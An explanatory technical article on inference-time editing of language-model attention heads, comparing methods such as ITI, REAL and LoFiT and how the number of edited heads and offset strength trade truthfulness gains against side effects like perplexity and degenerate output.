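# How Many Attention Heads to Edit and How Strongly: Effects and Side Effects in Language Models

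## What is changed when attention heads are edited, and how is the dose measured?

Attention-head editing changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. The user adds a fixed vector, called the offset, to the output of some of the model's attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known version, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), to make Meta's LLaMA models answer more truthfully when a question invites a common misconception.

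The dose of an edit of this kind has two parts, the head count K, which is the number of heads that receive an offset, and the strength α, which is the multiplier on that offset. As in medicine, a larger dose can bring more of the wanted effect and also more side effects. Li and colleagues reported this kind of tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness when they introduced the method.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

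A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In LLaMA-7B, the model in most of the early ITI experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

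Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads side by side, 32 of them per layer in LLaMA-7B. A head first projects the stream down to a much shorter vector (128 numbers in LLaMA-7B). It then computes how much weight each earlier token should get for the current one, and outputs the weighted sum. Finally a matrix maps that short output back up to the width of the stream. With the feed-forward part left out, the update for one token at layer *l* is

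$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, z_l^h, \qquad z_l^h = \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

where x is the stream, H the number of heads in the layer, P the matrix that projects down, Att the attention step, and Q the matrix that maps back up. The short vector z is the head's output, and it is the thing that the edit changes. Many papers use a slightly different notation, in which the layer joins all its head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. The sum comes out the same.

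### How ITI builds the offset

ITI starts from question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, which come from TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). *Inference-Time Intervention* describes running the model on each question followed by its answer and recording the output of every head at the last token.

ITI then trains a probe for each head, a small linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of the head's output values into a probability that the answer is true. It trains the probe on four fifths of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the remaining fifth, the validation set. ITI ranks all heads by this validation accuracy and keeps the best K.

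A post on *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that probes on the best heads separated true from false answers with over 83% accuracy, while the model itself answered only 30% of the questions correctly when asked directly. This gap suggested that the model has information about truth that its answers do not reflect. The two figures are not quite comparable, though, because a probe only has to judge an existing answer, and guessing between true and false is right about half the time.

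Rankings of this kind are also less precise than they look. *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a worked example in IBM's open-source steering toolkit, repeats the procedure on LLaMA-7B with 2,539 true and 3,252 false pairs. Its best head reached 79.7% accuracy, and the next nine lay between 76.2% and 77.2%. All ten were in layers 11 to 18. A probe that always answered "false" would be right on 56% of those pairs, so only accuracy above 56% is useful signal. An accuracy near 76% measured on a fifth of the pairs, about 1,160, has a standard error of more than one percentage point. The heads ranked second to tenth could therefore easily change order with a different random split, and the same must be true of heads near the cut-off at K.

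Once the heads are chosen, each needs a direction. ITI's preferred choice is the line from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, scaled to length one:

$$\theta_l^h = \frac{\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} \rVert}$$

In this version the probe is used only to pick heads, though Li and colleagues also tried using its weights as the direction of the offset. The last quantity needed is σ, the standard deviation of the head's recorded outputs after they are projected onto θ.

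The edit then adds α·σ·θ to every chosen head:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \left( z_l^h + \alpha \, \sigma_l^h \, \theta_l^h \right)$$

For heads outside the top K the added term is zero. The model applies the same addition again for each token it generates.

Multiplying by σ, the standard deviation of a head's output along its direction, scales the offset to each head's usual variation. Heads differ a lot in how widely their outputs vary, so an offset of fixed length would barely affect one head and overwhelm another. If σ is 0.2 for one head and 0.05 for another, the offsets at α = 15 are 3 and 0.75, each equal to fifteen standard deviations for its head. An unedited head's output would almost never lie that far from its average (in any distribution, fewer than one value in 200 does), so side effects at strengths of this order are unsurprising.

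### Why the edit is one constant vector per layer

Nothing in the added term depends on the text. The direction, the spread and the strength are all fixed before the model sees a prompt, and the matrix Q acts on a sum by acting on each part of it. The offset therefore separates from the rest of the computation, and all the offsets within a layer collapse into a single vector:

$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h \in S_l} \sigma_l^h \, Q_l^h \, \theta_l^h$$

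where S is the set of chosen heads in layer *l*. *Inference-Time Intervention* uses this formula to write the edit into the layer's bias term, a constant that the layer adds to its output whatever the input. After that, the edited model is an ordinary model with slightly different parameters, and running it costs nothing extra. Hugging Face's *honest llama 7B*, a download page for one such model, offers LLaMA-7B with the edit built in at K = 48 and α = 15. The edit can also stay outside the model. Hugging Face's *intervenable honest llama2 chat 7B* packs everything needed for Llama-2-7B-Chat into about 0.14 megabytes, but generation then takes about 1.8 times as long as usual.

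K and α also have different effects in the formula. Doubling α doubles every layer's vector without changing its direction. Increasing K adds heads, which changes the direction as well as the size, because each new head adds its own term to its layer's sum. That term may reinforce or partly cancel the terms of other heads in the layer. If the layer had no chosen heads before, the edit now applies there too.

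The added vector is constant, but later layers respond to the shifted stream in ways that depend on the text, so the final effect on the next word varies from one prompt to the next. ITI also measures its directions and spreads on the unedited model, whereas a chosen head in layer 18 of the edited model works on a stream that the edits in layers 11 to 17 have already shifted. The recorded σ may therefore no longer match the head's actual spread, and the error can grow as K and α rise.

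### Head count as a share of the model

The same number of edited heads can be a much larger share of one model than of another, so a head count is hard to interpret without the model's total. ITI edits 48 heads in LLaMA-7B, which is 4.7% of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32).

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | K = 48 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 3.0% |
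| LLaMA-7B and Llama 2-7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10.7% |

For this reason, *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) reports its settings as shares of a model's heads. The method learns the offsets by training instead of computing them from averages. K = 48 is its "3%" setting in Llama 2-13B and its "10%" setting in Gemma-7B. Shares make settings easier to compare across models but not fully comparable, since heads in Gemma-7B are wider than heads in LLaMA-7B (256 numbers against 128), and a tenth of the heads may sit in a few layers or be spread over most of them.

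### Why strengths do not carry over between methods

Strength is harder to compare across methods than head count, because α multiplies a vector whose length depends on the method. In Yin and colleagues' general form for head edits, the head output z becomes z + α·v, where v can have any length. In ITI, v has length σ. LoFiT learns v directly and needs no separate strength, because training sets both its length and direction.

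Yin and colleagues also compared ITI with Representation Engineering, a method that adds vectors to whole layers. They tuned both on validation data and chose α = 15 for ITI and α = 5 for Representation Engineering. These values don't show that ITI was three times as strong, because they multiply vectors of different lengths at different places in the network. The scale varies even within ITI. *Inference-Time Intervention* found that the best α depended on the type of direction the offset followed, even though σ standardised the offset in each case.

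The post *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* measures strength in a different unit, the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest activation. Multiplying a strength in this unit by that distance in standard deviations converts it to ITI's scale. An ITI strength of 15 is therefore 10 of these units if the averages lie 1.5 standard deviations apart, and 30 if they lie half a standard deviation apart.

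The edit also depends on which tokens receive the offset. A bias term acts on every token the model processes, including the prompt. IBM's toolkit can limit the edit to certain tokens, and its example applies the offset only after the prompt, which makes it a different edit even though K = 48 and α = 15 are the same. A fair comparison between methods needs a shared measure, such as the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream or, better, the change in behaviour each method achieves for the same amount of damage.

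### Measuring the intended effect

Most of the evidence on ITI and its successors comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model of the time answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

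In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer in its own words. The answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and as informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. True and Info are the percentages of answers that meet each criterion. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that gave no other answer would score 100% on True, and an edit that only made a model more evasive would look like an improvement on True.

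The main score in the ITI paper, True×Info, multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so it falls when answers turn empty. But the product equals the share of answers that are both true and informative only if the two qualities are unrelated, and evasive answers are uninformative but nearly always true. In Lin and colleagues' results, 58% of the best model's answers were true. 21% were both true and informative, and another 42% were informative but false, which makes 63% informative overall. The product of 58% and 63% is about 37%, well above 21%. Where a paper gives only the product, the share of answers that are both true and informative may be much lower.

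Scores also depend on the judge. Lin and colleagues used human judges and trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to replace them. It matched human judgments of truth in 90–96% of cases. ITI used automatic judges of this type. OpenAI later withdrew the underlying model, so Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 with a different prompt. Scores from the two methods are not strictly comparable, and a difference of a few points between papers may come from the judge.

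Two other scores need no judge because the model generates no text. They are computed from the probability it assigns to each answer in a prewritten list.

- MC1 uses one correct answer and several wrong ones, usually four or five. The model scores a point if the correct answer gets the highest probability.
- MC2 uses several correct and several wrong answers. The score is the probability on the correct ones divided by the probability on all of them.

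IBM's example divides each answer's log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer before scoring, so that short answers gain no advantage, while the original benchmark uses the plain likelihood. The two methods can favour different answers.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the benchmark's multiple-choice items without seeing the questions. In reply, the TruthfulQA team's *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* introduced a two-option version. Nearly all the models tested did better on two options than on the longer list, which the paper interpreted as a sign that models had not been exploiting the flaw and that older results probably stand. The team's concern was mainly about tests that show a model all the options at once, whereas the head-editing papers score each answer separately. Still, an offset could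 raise MC1 by favouring a style of wording that correct answers tend to share, so a gain on MC1 or MC2 alone is weaker evidence than one that also appears in written answers.

### Measuring the side effects

For an edit meant to make a model more truthful, True, MC1 and MC2 measure the intended effect, and Info measures a side effect. True×Info combines the two, so it is convenient for ranking settings but doesn't show how a setting changed each one. The other common measures cover behaviour that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

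Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over ordinary text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Small changes in cross-entropy are larger than they look, since a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 increases perplexity by 22%, from 7.4 to 9.0.

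KL divergence compares the edited model with the original instead of with the text. If p(v) is the original model's probability for a token v and q(v) the edited model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

averaged over positions in the text. It is zero when the edit changes nothing, and any change raises it, for better or worse. Cross-entropy can stay flat while KL divergence climbs, if the edited model makes different predictions that are about as good. *Inference-Time Intervention* tracks both measures on ordinary web text, where a shift in the predictions is mostly unwanted.

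Neither measure tests whether the edited model retains its knowledge. ITI and later papers test this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Random guessing would score 25%, and the side effect is the drop from the unedited model's score. Because MMLU only requires choosing among four options, a model could keep its score and still write noticeably worse prose.

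## What happens as the offset gets larger?

With the head count held fixed, a larger offset first improves a model's answers and then makes them worse. Li and colleagues found this pattern in the True×Info score on LLaMA-7B while choosing the settings for ITI. They used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to pick heads and directions and another 5% to compare settings, 81 questions in all, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. They chose K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15 by weighing several scores together, so True×Info may not peak at α = 15.

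Because of this shape, beating the unedited model is weak evidence that a strength is well chosen. The α used may be on the rising side, where a larger one would help, or on the falling side, where a smaller one would score the same and disturb everything else less. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for a best value and advised users to find their own by trial and error, with a higher α for those who care most about avoiding false answers.

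### The same strength along different directions

The effect of a given strength depends on the direction of the offset. *Inference-Time Intervention* compares four directions on LLaMA-7B and searches for the best α separately for each, so that a poorly chosen strength does not put any of them at a disadvantage.

| Direction | Best α | True×Info (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
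| No edit | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mean shift | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

Mean shift is ITI's usual direction, from the average false answer to the average true one. CCS (Contrast-Consistent Search) looks for a truth direction without labels for which answers are true, using only the fact that each pair contains one true and one false answer. The researchers used labels afterwards only to decide which end of the direction was truthful.

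Mean shift beat the probe weights by 7.5 points and tolerated a higher strength. Its True×Info varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 points over five runs against about 1 point for the probe weights, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Li and colleagues explain the lead by picturing true and false answers as two elongated, tilted clouds of points. The line that best separates such clouds need not be perpendicular to the line between their centres. A probe finds the best separating line, and an offset along its weights can push an output to where few true answers lie. An offset along the line between the centres moves the false cloud towards the true one. They conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

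Even at twenty standard deviations, the random direction raised True×Info by only 0.7 points and cross-entropy only from 2.16 to 2.19. A large disturbance is therefore not enough by itself to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. The result also suggests that the model can tolerate large shifts in the chosen heads, and that the damage at high strength depends on the offset's direction as well as its size in standard deviations.

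The random-direction control does not hold the size of the offset fixed, though. ITI measures σ separately along each direction, so if a head's outputs vary more along the truth direction than along a random one, the random offset is shorter at the same α. Random offsets from different heads also tend to partly cancel. Four unrelated vectors of equal length have a sum about twice as long as one of them, compared with four times as long if they all point the same way. A stricter test would use random offsets whose total length in each layer matches that of the truth offsets.

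### A full sweep on multiple-choice questions

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete set of values for the strength curve. Its method chooses heads differently from ITI. For each head, it trains a small neural network to compress the head's output into a short code, then ranks heads by how well these codes separate true answers from false ones. As in ITI, the offsets follow the difference between the averages for true and false answers.

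The sweep used Llama-2-7B-Chat with 48 edited heads, and the scores are MC1 percentages on TruthfulQA.

| Strength | ITI | REAL, same strength for all heads | REAL, weighted by head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 28.52 | 28.52 | 28.52 |
| 1 | 30.49 | 35.86 | 32.51 |
| 5 | 34.53 | 34.17 | 35.56 |
| 10 | 35.15 | 35.27 | 36.07 |
| 15 | 32.08 | 36.20 | 36.97 |
| 20 | 26.09 | 38.14 | 42.84 |
| 25 | 23.52 | 36.12 | 40.64 |
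| 30 | 21.93 | 33.09 | 35.62 |

ITI's gain peaked at 6.6 points at strength 10 and was gone by strength 20. At strength 30, its score was close to what guessing among five or six answers would give. The weighted version of REAL peaked at strength 20, where it scored 42.84 and ITI scored 26.09.

Most of that gap comes from the choice of heads. REAL with one strength for all heads differs from ITI only in which heads it edits, and it scored 12 points higher at strength 20. Multiplying each head's offset by its relevance score, divided by the highest score of any head, added another 4.7 points. These weights never exceed 1, so at a nominal strength of 20 most heads get a smaller offset than they would without weighting, which may explain part of the weighted version's tolerance of high strengths. Zhan and colleagues call this version adaptive, but each head's weight is the same for every prompt.

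The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The test split has 409 questions, so an MC1 score near 35% has a standard error of more than two points. The dip from 35.86 to 34.17 in the third column could easily be noise, but ITI's 13-point fall between strengths 10 and 30 is too large to be noise.

ITI peaks at 10 in this sweep, while the best α for mean shift on LLaMA-7B is 20. These results don't conflict, because they come from different models and metrics. The unit of α may also differ, since the formula in *REAL* multiplies the raw difference between the averages and contains no σ.

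True×Info falls at large offsets partly because the model's answers become less informative. This cannot explain why MC1 also eventually falls, since MC1 involves no written answers, so a strong offset must also damage the model's ability to rank true answers above false ones.

### Why the curve bends

*Inference-Time Intervention* gives a geometric explanation. In the best head of LLaMA-7B, the outputs for true and false answers overlap heavily. A second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance, so the information about truth is spread over several dimensions of the head's output. Those dimensions also hold other information, so any shift along a truth direction distorts something else. The distortion grows with the length of the shift, while the benefit stops growing once the answers are true.

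Li and colleagues also offered an intuition for why the curve rises at all. Disturbing a single head hardly affects low-level abilities such as fluency, as the random-direction result suggests, but pushing many heads in a coordinated way can change a high-level tendency such as telling the truth. This explanation fits the data but includes no formula for where the curve turns.

### A theory of steering strength

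*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a more exact account for the case where a single vector is added to a whole layer. It replaces the language model with a much simpler one and proves how that model's predictions change with α.

In the simplified setting, a concept is a set of words. The vocabulary splits into non-overlapping groups of equal size, such as lowercase letters, uppercase letters and Greek letters. Each context contains words from only one group, though the next word can come from any group. A word's probability depends only on whether the context comes from the word's own group, and is higher if it does.

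The simplified model stores one vector **h** for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every word. A softmax (a function that exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one) turns the scores into probabilities. The theory assumes perfect training, meaning that these probabilities match the training data exactly. The steering vector **v** is the average **h** over contexts from the target concept minus the average over other contexts, much like ITI's mean shift. The edit replaces **h** with **h** + α**v**.

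Each word *z* then has a number M(z), which the paper calls its log-odds. It is the average log-probability of *z* in the contexts that show the concept, minus the same average in the contexts that do not. Because scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, adding α**v** raises the score of each word by αM(z), plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The edited probabilities are therefore

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

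The probabilities in this formula sum to 1, so words can't all gain. As α rises, a word's probability increases only while its M is above the probability-weighted average of M. That average also rises with α, because probability shifts to words with higher M. It eventually exceeds the M of every word except those with the highest M, and a word's probability falls once the average passes its M.

For example, in a made-up vocabulary of three words, word A has M = 2 and starts at 5%, word B has M = 1 and starts at 15%, and word C has M = 0 and starts at 80%.

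| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 4 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Word B belongs to the target concept, and a moderate edit raises its probability. That probability peaks at about 27% near α = 1.4, then falls as A's probability comes to dominate. If a good answer needs B, increasing α helps up to that point and hurts beyond it.

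Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this rise and fall, which they call a bump, holds for every word except those with the highest or lowest M. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it. Over some range of strengths, off-target words are therefore already falling while many target words are still rising, and the paper calls this range a possible sweet spot. The strength at which each word peaks also depends on the context, so no single α can be ideal for every prompt.

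The probability of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off, because the words that dominate at high strength also belong to the concept. A measure that only detects whether the concept is present could therefore keep improving long after the text has become useless. True×Info eventually falls because it requires a sensible, informative answer, which a model that repeats a few favoured words cannot give.

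Cross-entropy gets worse for any edit in this setting. For small strengths the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where π is the share of context *j* in the data and Var is the variance of M over the words that follow it. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, and close to a minimum the curve is flat. The gain in the target concept, by contrast, starts out proportional to α. Halving a small strength therefore gives up about half of the gain but saves about three quarters of the cost.

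The squared growth applies only near zero. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before turning it into a prediction, so a huge offset shrinks whatever else the stream contains. If the offset is perpendicular to the original stream vector and equally long, the original content keeps about 71% of its size after rescaling. With an offset three times as long, it keeps about 32%. The paper proved that in real transformers, as α grows very large, the prediction approaches one fixed by the steering vector alone, whatever the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off at a high value.

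### How well the theory fits real models

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They found the bump in next-word probabilities in all the model families. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest at α = 0 and flattened out at large strengths, as predicted.

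The predicted S-shape only partly fit the results for concept probability. To measure this probability, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and asked another language model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They describe the S-shape as "more often true than false" in their additional tests. It was less clean for harder concepts such as lying than for easy ones such as joy, and it often failed when they edited early layers. In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the output broke down.

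One of the failures came from the measurement. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" produced a dose-response curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.

### From whole-layer vectors to head offsets

The theory covers one vector added to the stream at one layer, whereas ITI edits selected heads in several layers. Part of the theory still applies to ITI. The offsets within a layer add up to one constant vector, so editing heads in a single layer is the same as adding that vector to the stream. The result for very large strengths also extends to edits in several layers. Each attention and feed-forward step in these models rescales its input first, so its output stays bounded, while the sum of the added vectors grows in proportion to α. When α is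 large enough, the prediction depends only on that sum, unless the layers' vectors cancel exactly.

The results for the simplified model are a looser guide. They treat a concept as a set of words, but the words that make an answer true depend on the question. For example, "yes" can be true for one question and false for another. An offset towards truth probably works through features such as caution or a preference for literal answers. The simplified model also goes directly from the edited vector to the prediction, while an edited head in the middle of LLaMA-7B has many layers after it. The bump is a plausible explanation for ITI's inverted U, but none of these experiments tested it on head offsets.

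Strengths in the theory and in ITI are not directly comparable, because a strength of 1 adds the whole difference between the two averages in the theory but one standard deviation in ITI. The experiments on whole layers went up to α = 200.

### Finding the usable range prompt by prompt

Prompts respond at different strengths, which benchmark averages hide. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, measured each prompt's response at each strength. They added whole-layer vectors to two models of 8 billion parameters, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their vector was the average activation on requests a model should refuse minus the average on requests it should answer, so adding it makes a model refuse more. They scaled it to length one and added it at layer 16.

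Some tests used harmless requests, which an unedited model usually answers. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that look harmful, and Alpaca contains ordinary instructions. For each of 100 prompts per benchmark, the researchers raised the dose in small steps up to 8 and generated a 256-token reply at each step. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, an answer, off-topic text or gibberish. The researchers also checked whether each reply was degenerate, meaning it repeated itself or ended in a loop.

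The paper calls it a flip when the behaviour changes and the reply is still clean. A prompt's usable range runs from the lowest dose that produces a flip up to just below the lowest dose that gives a degenerate reply. If the degenerate reply appears at a lower dose than the flip, the prompt has no usable range, and the researchers counted it as lost.

With the best vector on Tülu-3-8B, the median prompt flipped at a nominal dose of 1 on OR-Bench, 3 on XSTest and 4 on Alpaca. With the same vector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it flipped at 2.5, 5 and 6. The length actually added was 1.36 times the nominal dose on Tülu and 1.14 times on Llama, so the two models differ less in added length than in nominal dose. Across all five benchmarks in the study, the vector lost 1% of prompts to degeneration on Tülu and 2.8% on Llama.

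Under this protocol, a flip at any dose counted as a success. The vector flipped 97% of the Alpaca prompts on Tülu, but a user who must fix one strength in advance should expect a lower rate, because that strength has to work both for prompts that flip at 1 and for prompts that flip at 6. The theory would predict this problem, since its peaks depend on context.

Bodin and colleagues ruled out any dose at which more than 10% of replies across a set of prompts were degenerate. They also tested the opposite edit, which subtracts the vector to make a model refuse less. On one benchmark with Tülu-3-8B, the target behaviour appeared in 3% of replies without an edit, 39% at dose 4, 80% at dose 6 and 88% at dose 8, then fell to 33% at dose 12. Degenerate replies rose from 1% at dose 6 to 18% at dose 8 and 100% at dose 12. Dose 6 is the highest in this series that meets the limit, although the target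 behaviour was still increasing at dose 8. The judge counted a third of the replies at dose 12 as showing the target behaviour even though all of them were degenerate, so a curve of the target behaviour alone would make the edit look better than it was.

The random direction in this study had more effect than the one in ITI. On Tülu it flipped only 2% of the Alpaca prompts, but an average of about 36% of the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench. Requests that resemble harmful ones are probably close to the line between an answer and a refusal, where a push in almost any direction can change the outcome. Testing many doses also gives each prompt many chances to flip by accident. A random-direction control is therefore worth running on every new benchmark.

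No published sweep of ITI's strength includes this kind of record for each prompt. The MC1 curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat does give an upper bound on the strength, because ITI's score falls below the unedited model's somewhere between strengths 15 and 20. A limit on degenerate replies could only lower that bound, and MC1 cannot measure by how much because the model writes no text in that test.

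## What happens as more heads are edited?

Editing more heads at a fixed strength first improves the result and then worsens it, much as raising the strength does. Setting each head's offset through training avoids this damage, and accuracy rises with the head count and then levels off. The best head counts in published work range from eight, less than 1% of the model's heads, to about 38%. This variation seems to come mostly from how each method controls the size of its edits, and less from the task or the quality of the head selection.

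### Editing every head at once

The inverted U in ITI's sweep applies to the number of heads edited as well as to α, since *Inference-Time Intervention* treats both as parts of the intervention strength. A separate experiment tested whether ITI needs to choose heads by comparing the usual edit with two alternatives, each at its own best α.

One alternative gives an offset to all 1,024 heads. The other picks individual numbers from the heads' outputs instead of whole heads. The researchers joined the outputs of all heads into one vector of 131,072 numbers, trained a single probe on it, and kept the numbers with the largest absolute probe weights. They kept as many numbers as the chosen heads contain, which is 6,144 for 48 heads.

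| What receives an offset | Best α | True×Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Single numbers | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 28.7 | 4.01 | 1.95 |
| Chosen heads | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

Editing all heads raised True×Info by 4.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the chosen heads. At its best setting, the all-heads edit did little damage to ordinary text, but strengths above 5 lowered True×Info before the edit had gained much. The advantage of choosing heads appeared only in written answers. On multiple choice, all three edits scored between 28.3 and 28.8, a difference well within the sampling error for 817 questions.

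The single-number edit produced the most true answers but badly damaged the model's general predictions. Its cross-entropy was 4.01, a perplexity of about 55, compared with about 9 for the unedited model. Judging from its True and True×Info scores, only about 71% of its answers were informative, compared with about 94% for the chosen heads. One possible reason is that 6,144 numbers across 1,024 heads average six per head, so the offset includes only a few components of the difference between a head's false and true averages.

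The joint probe helps explain why most heads add so little. It reached 84.4% validation accuracy using every head, compared with 83.3% for the best single head. That difference is roughly one standard error on a validation set of about 1,180 pairs. The other heads therefore hold little information about truth that the best head lacks, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

The edit shifts those other heads by as many standard deviations as the best head, even if they barely distinguish true from false answers. Suppose the averages for true and false answers lie one standard deviation apart in a good head and a tenth of one apart in a poor head. At α = 15, the offset is 15 times the gap in the good head and 150 times the gap in the poor one. The poor head's direction is also mostly sampling noise, so editing each such head disturbs the model with little benefit.

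### The curve for fixed offsets

Zhan and colleagues varied the number of edited heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat from one to all 1,024. The table gives MC1 percentages on TruthfulQA for the unweighted and weighted versions of REAL.

| Edited heads | Share of model | REAL, same strength for all heads | REAL, weighted by head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.52 | 28.52 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 30.88 | 30.88 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 35.66 | 34.93 |
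| 5 | 0.5% | 37.13 | 37.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 37.62 | 37.38 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 36.20 | 36.03 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 39.82 | 39.70 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 39.82 | 40.68 |
| 48 | 4.7% | 36.88 | 36.97 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 36.13 | 37.58 |
| 80 | 7.8% | 31.09 | 36.05 |
| 100 | 9.8% | 29.07 | 35.62 |
| 200 | 19.5% | 27.35 | 29.66 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 17.82 | 31.38 |

ITI's probe-ranked heads gave a lower curve. ITI scored 27.25 with one or two heads, 30.70 with five and 31.44 with ten. With 100 heads it scored 25.18, below the unedited model, and with all 1,024 it scored 17.82. The unweighted version of REAL also scored 17.82 with all 1,024 heads, as expected, because the ranking doesn't matter when every head is treated the same way.

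Editing two heads raised the unweighted version's score by 7.1 points, compared with 11.3 at its best. With five to 50 heads, scores stayed between 36 and 41, each with a standard error of more than two points, so these differences are too small to show that editing 30 heads is better than editing ten. The drop from 39.82 at 30 heads to 29.07 at 100 is too large to be noise.

Zhan and colleagues probably used a strength of 15 throughout. The weighted version's score at 48 heads, 36.97, is identical to its score at strength 15 in their strength sweep. If so, the table shows the effect of adding heads without lowering the strength to compensate, and 30 heads is the best count only for that strength. In the strength sweep, 48 heads at strength 20 scored 42.84, higher than anything in this table.

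The weighted column suggests how much of the fall comes from editing heads too strongly. A head's relevance score is the probability that its code ranks a random true answer above a random false one. This is about 0.5 for a useless head and at most 1 for the best. The weighting scales each head's edit by its score divided by the best head's score, so even a useless head keeps at least about half of the full strength. Cutting the weaker heads' offsets by at most about half was therefore enough to raise the all-heads score from 17.82 to 31.38, slightly above the unedited model.

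### How LoFiT trains its offsets

LoFiT trains on a few hundred labelled examples while the model's own weights stay frozen. The first stage of training picks the heads, and the second sets their offsets.

To pick heads, LoFiT gives every head in the model a vector A of scaling factors, one for each number in the head's output z, and replaces that output with

$$z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factors start close to zero, so the model starts out almost unchanged. Training adjusts them to make correct answers more probable, while a penalty on their absolute values keeps most of them small. LoFiT then keeps the K heads with the longest A, because those are the heads whose output training changed most.

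LoFiT then discards the scaling factors and uses the same examples to train one offset v for each chosen head, so that the head outputs z + v at every token. The finished model differs from the original only by these offsets.

Yin and colleagues also tried picking heads more directly, by training offsets for every head and keeping the heads with the longest offsets. Across three models and three tasks, this averaged 69.9% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for picking heads with scaling factors. They suspect that offsets overfit more easily when used to pick heads, since a scaling factor can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces.

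On two reasoning tasks, MQuAKE and CLUTRR, accuracy rose as LoFiT edited more heads, then levelled off at 10–20% of them. MQuAKE states an invented fact in the prompt and asks a question that needs the fact plus one further step. CLUTRR tells a short story about a family and asks how two of its members are related. Yin and colleagues say that below 10% LoFiT has fewer than about 10,000 trainable parameters, too few to fit the task well.

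Their main results, from editing about 3% and 10% of heads, show how much the effect of editing more heads depends on the task. Scores are percentages, and the TruthfulQA scores are MC1.

| Model | TruthfulQA, 3% → 10% | MQuAKE, 3% → 10% | CLUTRR, 3% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.5 → 60.2 | 69.4 → 73.7 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 58.1 → 56.3 | 73.4 → 73.7 | 89.7 → 92.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 56.7 → 57.0 | 76.2 → 76.3 | 89.7 → 92.2 |

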